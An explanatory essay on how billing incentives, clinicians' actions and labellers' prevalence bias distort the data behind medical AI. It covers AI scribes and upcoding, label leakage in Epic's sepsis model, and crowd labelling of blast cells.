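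Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* compares outpatient billing in 2018 and 2024 at six large health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. The table gives the percentage of visits that doctors billed at the two highest levels.

| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
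|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3 | 64.8 | 59.8 | 67.2 |
| B | 42.9 | 57.6 | 40.9 | 52.7 |
| C | 60.5 | 80.0 | 65.3 | 72.9 |
| D | 44.5 | 63.7 | 50.4 | 60.2 |
| E | 47.5 | 67.0 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| F | 43.7 | 60.2 | 47.8 | 57.7 |

The increases are large, but they are weak evidence about scribes. The study has no comparison group and doesn't separate visits with a scribe from visits without one. The billing rules also changed in 2021, when doctors began to choose the billing level by the difficulty of their decisions or the total time spent. Trilliant had earlier found a similar national trend. Between 2018 and 2023, the share of visits to doctors' offices billed at the second-highest level for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0%.

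Trilliant thinks fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy between AI vendors or between doctors at unrelated health systems. But hospitals that face the same payment rules can shift their coding in the same direction without coordinating. Trilliant advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, so it has clients on both sides of the dispute.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California, San Francisco, compared changes in billing among 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with changes among 867 who did not. Adopters billed slightly more per visit and saw 0.8 more patients a week, which together added about $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare rates. Insurers did not reject their claims more often. However, the doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and the study cannot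 separate upcoding from accurate coding. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that another health system took in an extra $1,004 per provider each month, roughly four times the increase in the San Francisco study.

### Anemia after childbirth

The most detailed accusation against hospitals comes from the insurers that pay them. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers between April 2022 and March 2025. They focused on a code for anemia due to blood loss that can move a birth into a higher-paying billing group. Doctors often treat severe cases with a blood transfusion, which claims reliably record.

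Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their use of the code had grown. At hospitals where it grew by more than 30%, the share of maternity stays with the code tripled, from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. At the other hospitals, the share with the code rose from 7.9% to 8.2%, and the share with a transfusion stayed at 1.1%.

The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so some of the rise may have corrected earlier omissions. That would not explain why they ended up with a rate 50% higher than the rest. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where use of the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years, and reported that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for anemia. This is the strongest evidence of upcoding in the narrow sense, but it comes from one extreme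 hospital system, and the insurer had a financial interest in the result.

The evidence that AI caused the rise is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues had no data on which hospitals used AI for these bills, so they relied on the timing, surveys of adoption and press releases about new software. They estimated the extra spending on this one code at $22 million. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a later Blue Cross Blue Shield estimate that AI-assisted coding had added $942 million in costs through 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), a blog post on that analysis, about 70% of that amount came from secondary diagnoses, some of which software can find from a single laboratory result.

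Hospitals reject the charge. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association points out in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors manage many cases of anemia after childbirth with iron or observation, so a missing transfusion doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong. He is right about individual patients, but if most of the additional cases needed no transfusion, the code had come to cover milder illness than before while hospitals still collected the higher payment.

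The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes more severe coding to an ageing population, more chronic disease, new guidelines and simpler cases moving out of hospitals. Ageing cannot explain much of the more severe coding for women giving birth. The association, whose members receive the disputed payments, also cites a 5% rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as a sign that patients are sicker. That index is an average of payment-group weights, so upcoding would raise it too.

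The association's criticism of the insurers' own conduct is stronger. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses, so insurers gain from extra codes there, even though they lose from them when paying hospitals. The association cites an estimate from Medicare's advisory commission that insurers' upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments in 2025. Some insurers also automatically lower the level of hospitals' and doctors' claims without reading the notes. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies selling AI billing tools blame the billing system instead of AI, though they too have a financial interest in the dispute.

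The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and has no financial stake in medical billing, warns that AI tools could raise spending if they record more diagnoses, but it calls the overall effect uncertain. It found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy. Some AI scribes don't keep the recording or transcript, which makes it harder to check a note against what the patient and doctor said.

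### What a model learns from the codes

A model can be more accurate than the coders who supplied its labels. *Disease phenotyping using deep learning* (2018) describes a model trained on coders' decisions about which patients had diabetes. Its predictions differed from the coders' decisions in 2,082 of 16,797 test cases, and an expert review suggested that the coders were wrong in about 73% of those. That would mean they had miscoded at least 9% of all test cases, more often by leaving diabetes out than by adding it wrongly.

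*Dynamically Extracting Outcome-Specific Problem Lists from Clinical Notes with Guided Multi-Headed Attention* (2020) reports a similar result for a model that identified patients' medical problems from notes. Reviewers checked 50 cases in which the model confidently identified a problem that was missing from the codes, and they judged the model correct in 37. This is probably because many of the coders' omissions were random and averaged out over similar patients. Systematic omissions would not have averaged out. The paper warns that a model with a perfect score against the codes would have learned the coders' biases and mistakes.

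A rule change can alter what a label means even when the patients stay the same. Before Medicare's 2007 reform, a chronic disease was often enough to count as a complication. Afterwards, a patient generally needed a new acute illness or a sudden worsening of an old one. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite official figures showing that 77.7% of a set of patients from 2006 had a complication by the old definition, while 40.3% of the same patients had one by the new definition. A model trained on the old definition would therefore have predicted almost twice as many complications as hospitals recorded under the new one.

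Hospitals' use of the anemia code changed without a comparable change in its definition. At the hospitals where the code spread fastest, there was about one transfusion for every five anemia codes in spring 2022 and one for every ten in early 2025. At the other hospitals, the ratio stayed at about one for every seven. Suppose a developer had trained a model on the first group's 2022 records to predict which mothers would receive the code. If the mothers in 2025 were similar, the model would still have predicted the code for about 4% of them. The records showed 12.3%, so the model would have seemed to miss two thirds of the cases. Retraining it on newer records would have improved its score by teaching it the hospitals' new threshold for using the code. The same problem can affect any model whose developers define a disease by billing codes, as the developers of the sepsis model in the next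 section partly did.

Few studies have measured this effect in real models. The closest measurements come from *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers. It first compared the codes that two teams had separately assigned to the same 110 notes. On average, only 73% of the codes assigned to a note by either team were assigned by both. Auditors judged 90% of one team's codes and 86% of the other's to be defensible, and removing the rest raised the agreement only to 77%. Most of the disagreement was therefore between acceptable choices, such as whether to record only the main complaint or every condition in the note.

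Shing and colleagues then gave a language model a written description of the coding habits in each dataset. They scored its codes against the human ones on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and extra codes. For outpatient notes from several hospitals, the matching description raised the score from 28.8 to 55.2. A description of the most expansive habits lowered the score on every dataset, by 10 to 21 points. For hospital stays, even the matching description lowered the score, from 48.8 to 46.1, perhaps because Shing and colleagues had designed their descriptions around outpatient visits. The experiment shows that much of a coding model's apparent error can come from following different conventions from the human coders. But the model received these habits as instructions, so the result doesn't show how strongly a model learns them from training.

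The same study tested two older models trained on human codes for hospital stays. The better one scored 50.1 on hospital stays and between 11.4 and 29.6 on the four outpatient datasets. Coding habits probably contributed to the drop, since hospital stays averaged 14.5 codes and outpatient visits only 2.3. But the notes and patients also differed, so the drop cannot be attributed to habits alone. Shing and colleagues cite other studies in which coding models became less accurate at new hospitals or in later years. Measuring how much of a model's error comes from payment would require changing the payment rules while keeping the patients the same, which none of their own experiments did.

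Payment can distort a model's inputs as well as its labels. Medicare Advantage uses a formula that predicts each member's costs from their diagnoses, and insurers can hire reviewers to search old charts for more. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, model this choice. In the simplest case, with a single diagnosis measure, let θ be the payment for each unit of recorded severity, a the amount by which the insurer inflates the record, and h a number that sets how costly inflation is. The insurer's gain is

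θa − ½ha²,

which is largest when a = θ/h. Doubling the payment for a diagnosis therefore doubles the inflation. A diagnosis that predicts costs well in honest records will tend to earn a high payment, which gives insurers more reason to inflate it.

Medicare has responded by removing some diagnoses from the formula, including angina and a form of malnutrition in 2024. Kaur and colleagues argue that a diagnosis should not be dropped just because it is easy to inflate, since it may still help predict costs. The case for removal is stronger when a diagnosis that is harder to inflate carries much of the same information. In a test on a healthcare payments dataset with simulated upcoding, their method for choosing diagnoses made the formula more resistant to inflation while keeping much of its accuracy. The simulation followed patterns that earlier research had found in Medicare Advantage, but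 real insurers could respond to a new formula in other ways.

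## A sepsis model that learned from doctors' own actions

When a doctor orders a blood test, the hospital's computer records both the result and the time of the order. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, asked which of the two better predicts whether the patient will survive. They checked which of all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year, 2005–06, the hospitals still listed as alive three years later.

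For 233 of 272 common tests (86%), whether a patient had the test was related to their survival, regardless of the result and after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients who had any of 211 of these tests were less likely to survive. Those who had any of the other 22 were more likely to survive. These 22 included cholesterol tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

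Agniel and colleagues then predicted survival from each test's result, and separately from its timing: the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the patient's previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved on age, sex and race alone.

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. were less likely to be alive three years later than patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m., even though an abnormal count can be a sign of infection or leukemia. Of the 4 a.m. patients with normal counts, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of the 4 p.m. patients with abnormally low counts and 91.4% of those with abnormally high ones. The patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly sick. Many of the 4 a.m. patients were staying in the hospital, which explained some of the difference but not all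 of it.

A record of care is therefore also a record of what clinicians suspected. Agniel and colleagues argue that analysts should use this information instead of treating it as noise. That is sensible advice for predicting survival, but it is less helpful when a model is supposed to warn doctors about something they haven't noticed, because a clinician's order is in the record only if somebody has already noticed the problem.

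### How Epic built its first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. The early symptoms are vague, and many patients who have them don't have sepsis. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," the intensive care doctor Tom Valley said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

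Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half the patients in the United States, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model was meant to catch sepsis earlier. It gives every hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that this version had about 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, earlier hospital visits and medication orders.

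To train the model, Epic needed examples of patients with sepsis and a time at which each case began. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who evaluated the model, describes how Epic chose both. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and it set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Hospitals differ in how they bill for sepsis, and a code can reflect upcoding as well as illness. Because the onset depended on clinicians' actions, the model was trained to predict when they would recognise sepsis, and, as Singh put it, "we know that clinicians miss sepsis."

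### Two evaluations at Michigan

Both Michigan evaluations measured the model by its AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 2, 5 and 6. The patient with sepsis scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A perfect model gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. An AUROC of 0.63 means the model is right about 63% of such pairs, though news reports often describe it as "right 63% of the time". The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it stays the same wherever a hospital sets the threshold for an alert.

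Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The first independent test at Michigan, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), found 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found a similar AUROC of 0.65, although results varied widely between hospitals.

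The 2021 evaluation showed that the model predicted poorly. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how much of its remaining accuracy depended on doctors' own actions. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They defined sepsis by two sets of federal criteria, neither of which relied on billing codes alone. They also noted when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (lactate builds up when organs are short of oxygen), since any of these orders suggests that clinicians were considering sepsis. Then they calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

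| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases that triggered an alert | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of the alerted patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. So before doctors had acted, an alert from the model carried practically no information.

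### Whether the model was reading the doctors

Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher on the study, told the University of Michigan that some of the model's inputs probably encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". The figures in the table fit that explanation but aren't enough to establish it, because much of the drop from 0.87 to 0.62 would happen with any model. Once a patient meets the criteria for sepsis, their organs are failing and their test results show it, so scores from then on should be more accurate even if the model ignores everything doctors do.

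The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is more informative. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues repeated the calculation for each type of order. The AUROC was 0.53 when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture, and 0.61 when they counted only scores from before the first fluids. Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect a serious infection, so the model lost most of its accuracy when the calculation left out scores made after that suspicion first entered the record.

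An innocent explanation is that the model had less data before treatment. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file by the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time they met the criteria for sepsis. To test this explanation, Kamran and colleagues sorted the sepsis cases into five groups by how many orders were on file when treatment began. In every group, the model's predictions were worse before treatment than before patients met the criteria. The gap was smaller in the groups with more data, though, so a shortage of data was part of the problem.

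They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits, but no orders. Before patients met the sepsis criteria, it was nearly as accurate as Epic's model, with an AUROC of 0.60. Before any sign of treatment, its AUROC fell to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model.

Kamran and colleagues take the larger loss as a sign that Epic's model depended more on clinicians' behavior. That seems right, but a baseline model with no access to orders also lost 9 points, so only about 6 of Epic's 15 can be attributed to orders with any confidence. The true figure could be higher, because the baseline model still reflected some of clinicians' judgment. Nurses check a patient more often when they are worried, and Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often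 were more likely to have a cardiac arrest.

The scoring method may also have lowered both models' results. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score each stay reached before the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had far longer to reach a high score by chance. This could help explain how a model could perform slightly worse than a coin toss.

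So the orders accounted for some of the model's apparent accuracy, but probably not for all of the accuracy it lost. Either way, the early scores were no use to a doctor at Michigan.

### Leaked inputs and distorted labels

Kamran and colleagues call the problem they tested "label leakage". The term generally means that a model's inputs contain traces of the answer that would not be available when somebody needs the prediction. Despite the name, the fault lies in the inputs rather than the labels. Even if an antibiotic order is recorded accurately and the patient does have sepsis, a model that relies on the order will do well in a test on old records and then alert doctors to cases they are already treating.

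Taking the antibiotic orders out of the inputs would not correct distorted labels, which are a separate fault. If 100 patients on a ward have sepsis and doctors recognise and bill for 80 of them, the other 20 enter the training data labelled as not having sepsis. Training then pushes the model to give low scores to similar patients, the ones an early warning should find. A model that reproduced every label would miss all 20 and still get an AUROC of 1 when tested against those labels.

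Epic's first model was open to both faults. Kamran and colleagues measured the effect of removing late inputs, but nobody has measured the effect of the labels. That would require retraining the same model on cases identified without relying on doctors to recognize sepsis, then comparing the two versions. The gap between Epic's 0.76–0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 comes partly from the change of labels, but the first Michigan team also studied different patients and treated the timing of scores differently. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and its onset.

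Incentives also affect when clinicians place these orders. Medicare's quality measure for sepsis encourages hospitals to treat it early, and Kamran and colleagues suggest that this may lead American clinicians to start treatment well before a diagnosis is definite. If so, changing the measure would also shift any onset time based on when treatment starts.

### Epic's reply

Epic rejected the 2021 findings. In a statement to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company said that doctors recognise many cases themselves and that the model is meant to find the harder ones. It said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Epic also told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to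 flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on.

The complaint about the threshold is weak. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan used 6. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the 67% it already missed, and the AUROC would have stayed the same. The 183 patients are a better argument, because the model was built to find patients like them. But they made up 7% of the sepsis cases, and the model issued alerts on 6,971 stays to find them, or about 38 stays for each patient.

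Epic answered the 2024 study with results from hospitals that had used the model on real patients. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson said published studies had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. The most useful evidence of this kind comes from a randomized trial at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, an AJMC article by people who ran the project, says the trial assigned about 600 patients to two groups over five months. MetroHealth reports that patients whose clinicians saw the warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital.

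The trial is consistent with the finding that the model follows doctors' suspicions. It tested the alert together with a new routine in which pharmacists and doctors responded as a team, and Barey told Siwicki that people, process and technology had worked "in concert". An alert that only repeats what one doctor already suspects could still bring a pharmacist to the bedside and get antibiotics to the patient faster. It is uncertain whether this happens elsewhere, since Kamran and colleagues cite another hospital study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics.

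### The revised model

Epic started work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan evaluation came out, and released it in 2022. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that the company had switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that did not exist when Epic developed the original. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the new model also relies less on antibiotic orders, and Epic now recommends that each hospital train it on its own patients.

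In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, according to Epic figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same 227,091 visits to four health systems, including Michigan's. Version 2 had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the system, and version 1 between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC fell by about 0.02, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Michigan, where version 1 had an AUROC of 0.47 in the earlier study, version 2 had one of 0.80 in this test.

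The improvement from 0.47 to 0.80 is large, but part of it comes from the studies including different patients. Kamran and colleagues studied people who had been admitted to the hospital. Wong and colleagues also included people who came to the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The fairest evidence of progress is that version 2 outperformed version 1 on the same patients at all four of Wong's sites.

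Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test. With sepsis defined by Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. This fall is hard to interpret. Leakage could have caused it, but the mix of patients had probably changed, since another measure of accuracy, which rises when the disease is more common, went up in the same test.

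A model can also rank patients well over a whole stay but be of little help at a given moment. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. It fell to 0.62 when they tested, for every hour of every stay, whether recent scores picked out the patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours. There were 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues found higher AUROCs in a similar test, between 0.75 and 0.85 over twelve hours, but their hospitals had trained the model on local data.

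Epic now defines its cases by Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes, but the labels still depend on clinicians' actions. Sepsis-3 requires a failing organ and a suspected infection. A computer can't look up whether a clinician suspected an infection, so researchers infer it from the record. They count a patient as having a suspected infection if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics within a set period. Dutta and colleagues also date the start of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics.

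An alert can therefore help create the label that later makes it look correct. If a warning prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, a patient with organ trouble from another cause may be labeled as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, because clinicians at all four systems were seeing the alerts. They found no rise in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which is somewhat reassuring, but version 1 had already been sending alerts. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, as did Tuttle and colleagues. Both studies still found AUROCs close to 0.9 when they used each patient's highest score.

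Hiding the scores doesn't correct the labels of patients whose sepsis doctors miss. Wong and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out every case of sepsis that never led to cultures and antibiotics. Physicians could look for these cases by reading charts, the accepted standard for diagnosing sepsis after the fact, but reading the charts for all 227,091 visits is hardly practical. Until somebody does this for a sample, a patient with untreated sepsis counts as healthy in both the training and testing of version 2, and a high score for that patient counts as a false alarm.

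## Crowd workers who miss rare cancer cells

Missed cases are easier to count in images than in hospital records, because researchers can show people pictures that specialists have already labelled. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They asked people whether each picture of a white blood cell showed a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukemia or another blood cancer. They traced the mistakes from individuals to crowds, and then into image models trained on the crowds' labels.

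They were studying the prevalence effect: people who rarely meet a positive case begin to miss the ones that do appear.

### Why people miss rare targets

In a 2005 visual search experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 30% of targets when only 1% of searches contained one, compared with 7% when half did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

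Experts make the same mistake at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of the screening cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. But radiologists presumably try harder with real patients, which should have reduced the misses in the clinic.

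Extra misses could arise in two ways. People might become worse at telling targets from other items, or they might demand more evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory separates the two with the hit rate H, the share of targets a person reports, and the false alarm rate F, the share of other items the person wrongly reports:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

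Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A person with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If the person grows more cautious but sees just as well, c rises and d′ stays the same. When misses rise from 10% to 30%, false alarms fall from 10% to 2%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a large shift in the criterion when targets were rare, but no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller than the reported average, because shifts tended to be larger in small studies, which can happen when striking results are more likely to be published.

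Workers often have good reason to hesitate before reporting something rare. Suppose a feature is twice as common among blasts as among normal cells. If half of all cells are blasts, the odds that a cell with the feature is a blast are 2 to 1, a 67% chance. If only 10% are blasts, the odds are 2 to 9, an 18% chance, and a worker who wants to be right as often as possible should label the cell normal. But then every blast with the feature enters the training data as a normal cell.

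People can adjust to how rare a cell is only if they know it is rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, gave the blood cell task to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals. When the share of blasts dropped from 50% to 20%, both groups became less willing to call a cell a blast if they were told after each answer whether they were right, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's willingness changed significantly.

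### Crowds that missed more than individuals

Epping and colleagues first reanalysed two experiments that Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues had published in 2021. Students at Vanderbilt University judged images from a set of 300, half of them blasts. Before each block of images, the researchers told the students what share would be blasts, and gave no feedback after the practice rounds. In one experiment, 39 students completed blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts. In the other, 57 students completed two blocks with 50% blasts and then twelve with either 10% or 90%.

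As blasts became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average.

To simulate a crowd, Epping and colleagues drew seven students' answers to each image at random and took the majority. They repeated this 100 times, and also tried crowds of one, three and five. Larger crowds made fewer errors of almost every kind. But when only 10% of the images were blasts, larger crowds missed more of them, because most individual answers to a blast were wrong. Larger crowds also raised more false alarms when 90% of the images were blasts.

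Because 51.1% is barely more than half, a majority vote among seven independent and equally accurate voters should raise it only slightly, to about 52.4%. The bigger problem for a developer is that six extra labels per image don't improve results on the cells that matter most.

### A labelling contest with cash prizes

The second study took place on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete to label medical images. Centaur Labs runs the app, and two of the study's six authors work there. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) reports an earlier experiment on the app with 803 users. Medical students were the largest group, at 337. When asked why they took part, 518 users chose improving their skills and 248 chose earning money.

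Like many labelling operations, DiagnosUs mixes images the customer wants labelled with feedback images, for which the company already knows the answer. It uses the feedback images to teach and score workers. Workers see the correct answer only after labelling a feedback image.

Epping and colleagues kept blasts at 20% of the unlabelled images but made them either 20% or 50% of the feedback images. They also varied how workers responded, using either a yes-or-no answer or a slider for the probability that a cell was a blast. They randomly divided the app's users into four groups, one for each combination, and 290 people took part, with 67 to 75 in each group.

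The contest began after eight practice images. Workers received feedback on one third of the images and could take as long as they liked over each. They had to judge at least 200 images to qualify for a prize. First place in each contest won $30, and the prizes fell to $1 for eighth to twelfth place. Rankings depended only on the images with feedback. Workers who answered yes or no competed on accuracy, and those who stated probabilities competed on a score designed to reward honest estimates.

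The prizes gave the yes-or-no workers different incentives. A worker could score 80% by always answering "no" when 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, but only 50% when half of them did. Balanced feedback also raised the share of blasts among all the images a worker saw, from 20% to about 30%. The experiment therefore shows only the combined effect of changing the feedback images, not how much workers learned from the corrections or how much they gained by answering differently.

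The collection had too few normal cells to make blasts rare, so Epping and colleagues used each normal cell four times, once in its original position and three times rotated. The 750 unlabelled images therefore showed 150 blasts and only 150 different normal cells. The false alarm rates come from those 150 normal cells, which probably vary less than 600 different ones would.

### Misses and false alarms

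Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms for both kinds of answer, in individuals and in crowds. The two error rates became much closer. Every group labeled the same kind of images, so the choice of feedback images had changed the labels.

The gain came with more false alarms. The set contained four normal images for every blast, so a one-percentage-point rise in the false alarm rate added four times as many wrong labels as a one-point drop in the miss rate removed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier for helping people find rare targets. The only one that worked, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

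The table shows the error rates on the unlabelled images when 20% of the feedback images were blasts. A crowd label is the average of nine workers' answers and counts as "blast" if that average exceeds 50%. The corrections in the last rows are explained below.

| Labels | Blasts missed | Normal cells called blasts |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, yes-or-no answers or stated probabilities | 35–40% | 10–15% |
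| Individuals, each person's probabilities corrected | about 58% | about 3% |
| Crowd, yes-or-no answers | 28% | under 3% |
| Crowd, stated probabilities | between 9% and 28% | under 3% |
| Crowd, each person's probabilities corrected | about 55% | under 3% |
| Crowd, individual and crowd probabilities both corrected | about 9% | about 3% |

Individually, the uncorrected workers mislabelled between 15% and 20% of the images, hardly better than the 20% they would have got wrong by never reporting a blast. Stating probabilities did not noticeably reduce their misses and helped only when their answers were combined, because an average of probabilities keeps some of each worker's doubt. If four workers are 90% sure of a blast and five think it 40% likely, the average is 62% in favour of a blast, whereas a vote would go five to four against.

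The habits workers form from feedback can outlast a contest. In Wolfe's experiment, users sorted pictures of skin into melanomas and harmless moles. They were more reluctant to report melanoma in the round after one with feedback and 20% melanomas than in the round after one with feedback and 50%. The gap between rounds could be more than a day, but its length made no significant difference. A company that changes its feedback images may therefore have to wait for workers' old habits to fade, and one customer's contest could affect the labels another customer receives.

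### Correcting the probabilities

Stated probabilities can be too low or too high in a consistent way, and Epping and colleagues used the feedback images to measure and correct this. Their formula works on log-odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. If p is the stated probability and f the corrected one, then

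ln(f / (1 − f)) = a ln(p / (1 − p)) + b.

The number b moves every probability up or down. If a is greater than 1, it pushes probabilities away from 50%, and if it is between 0 and 1, it pulls them towards 50%. Epping and colleagues chose the a and b that best fitted the known answers to the feedback images, then applied those values to the unlabelled images.

Suppose a and b are both 3, and a crowd gives a cell a 35% chance of being a blast. The log-odds of 35% are −0.62. Multiplying by 3 and adding 3 gives 1.14, or a probability of 76%, so the cell's label changes from normal to blast. A cell at 10% has log-odds of −2.20, which become −3.59, or a probability of about 3%. These values of a and b are invented, but they roughly match one of the study's crowd datasets. About 75% of the cells this crowd rated between 29% and 43% were blasts, while almost none of those near 10% were.

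Correcting each worker separately had raised the miss rate from 35–40% to about 58%. Epping and colleagues attribute this to the small number of feedback images per worker. Someone who judged the minimum of 200 images would have seen about 67 with feedback, and only about 13 of those would have been blasts, too few to fit a and b reliably.

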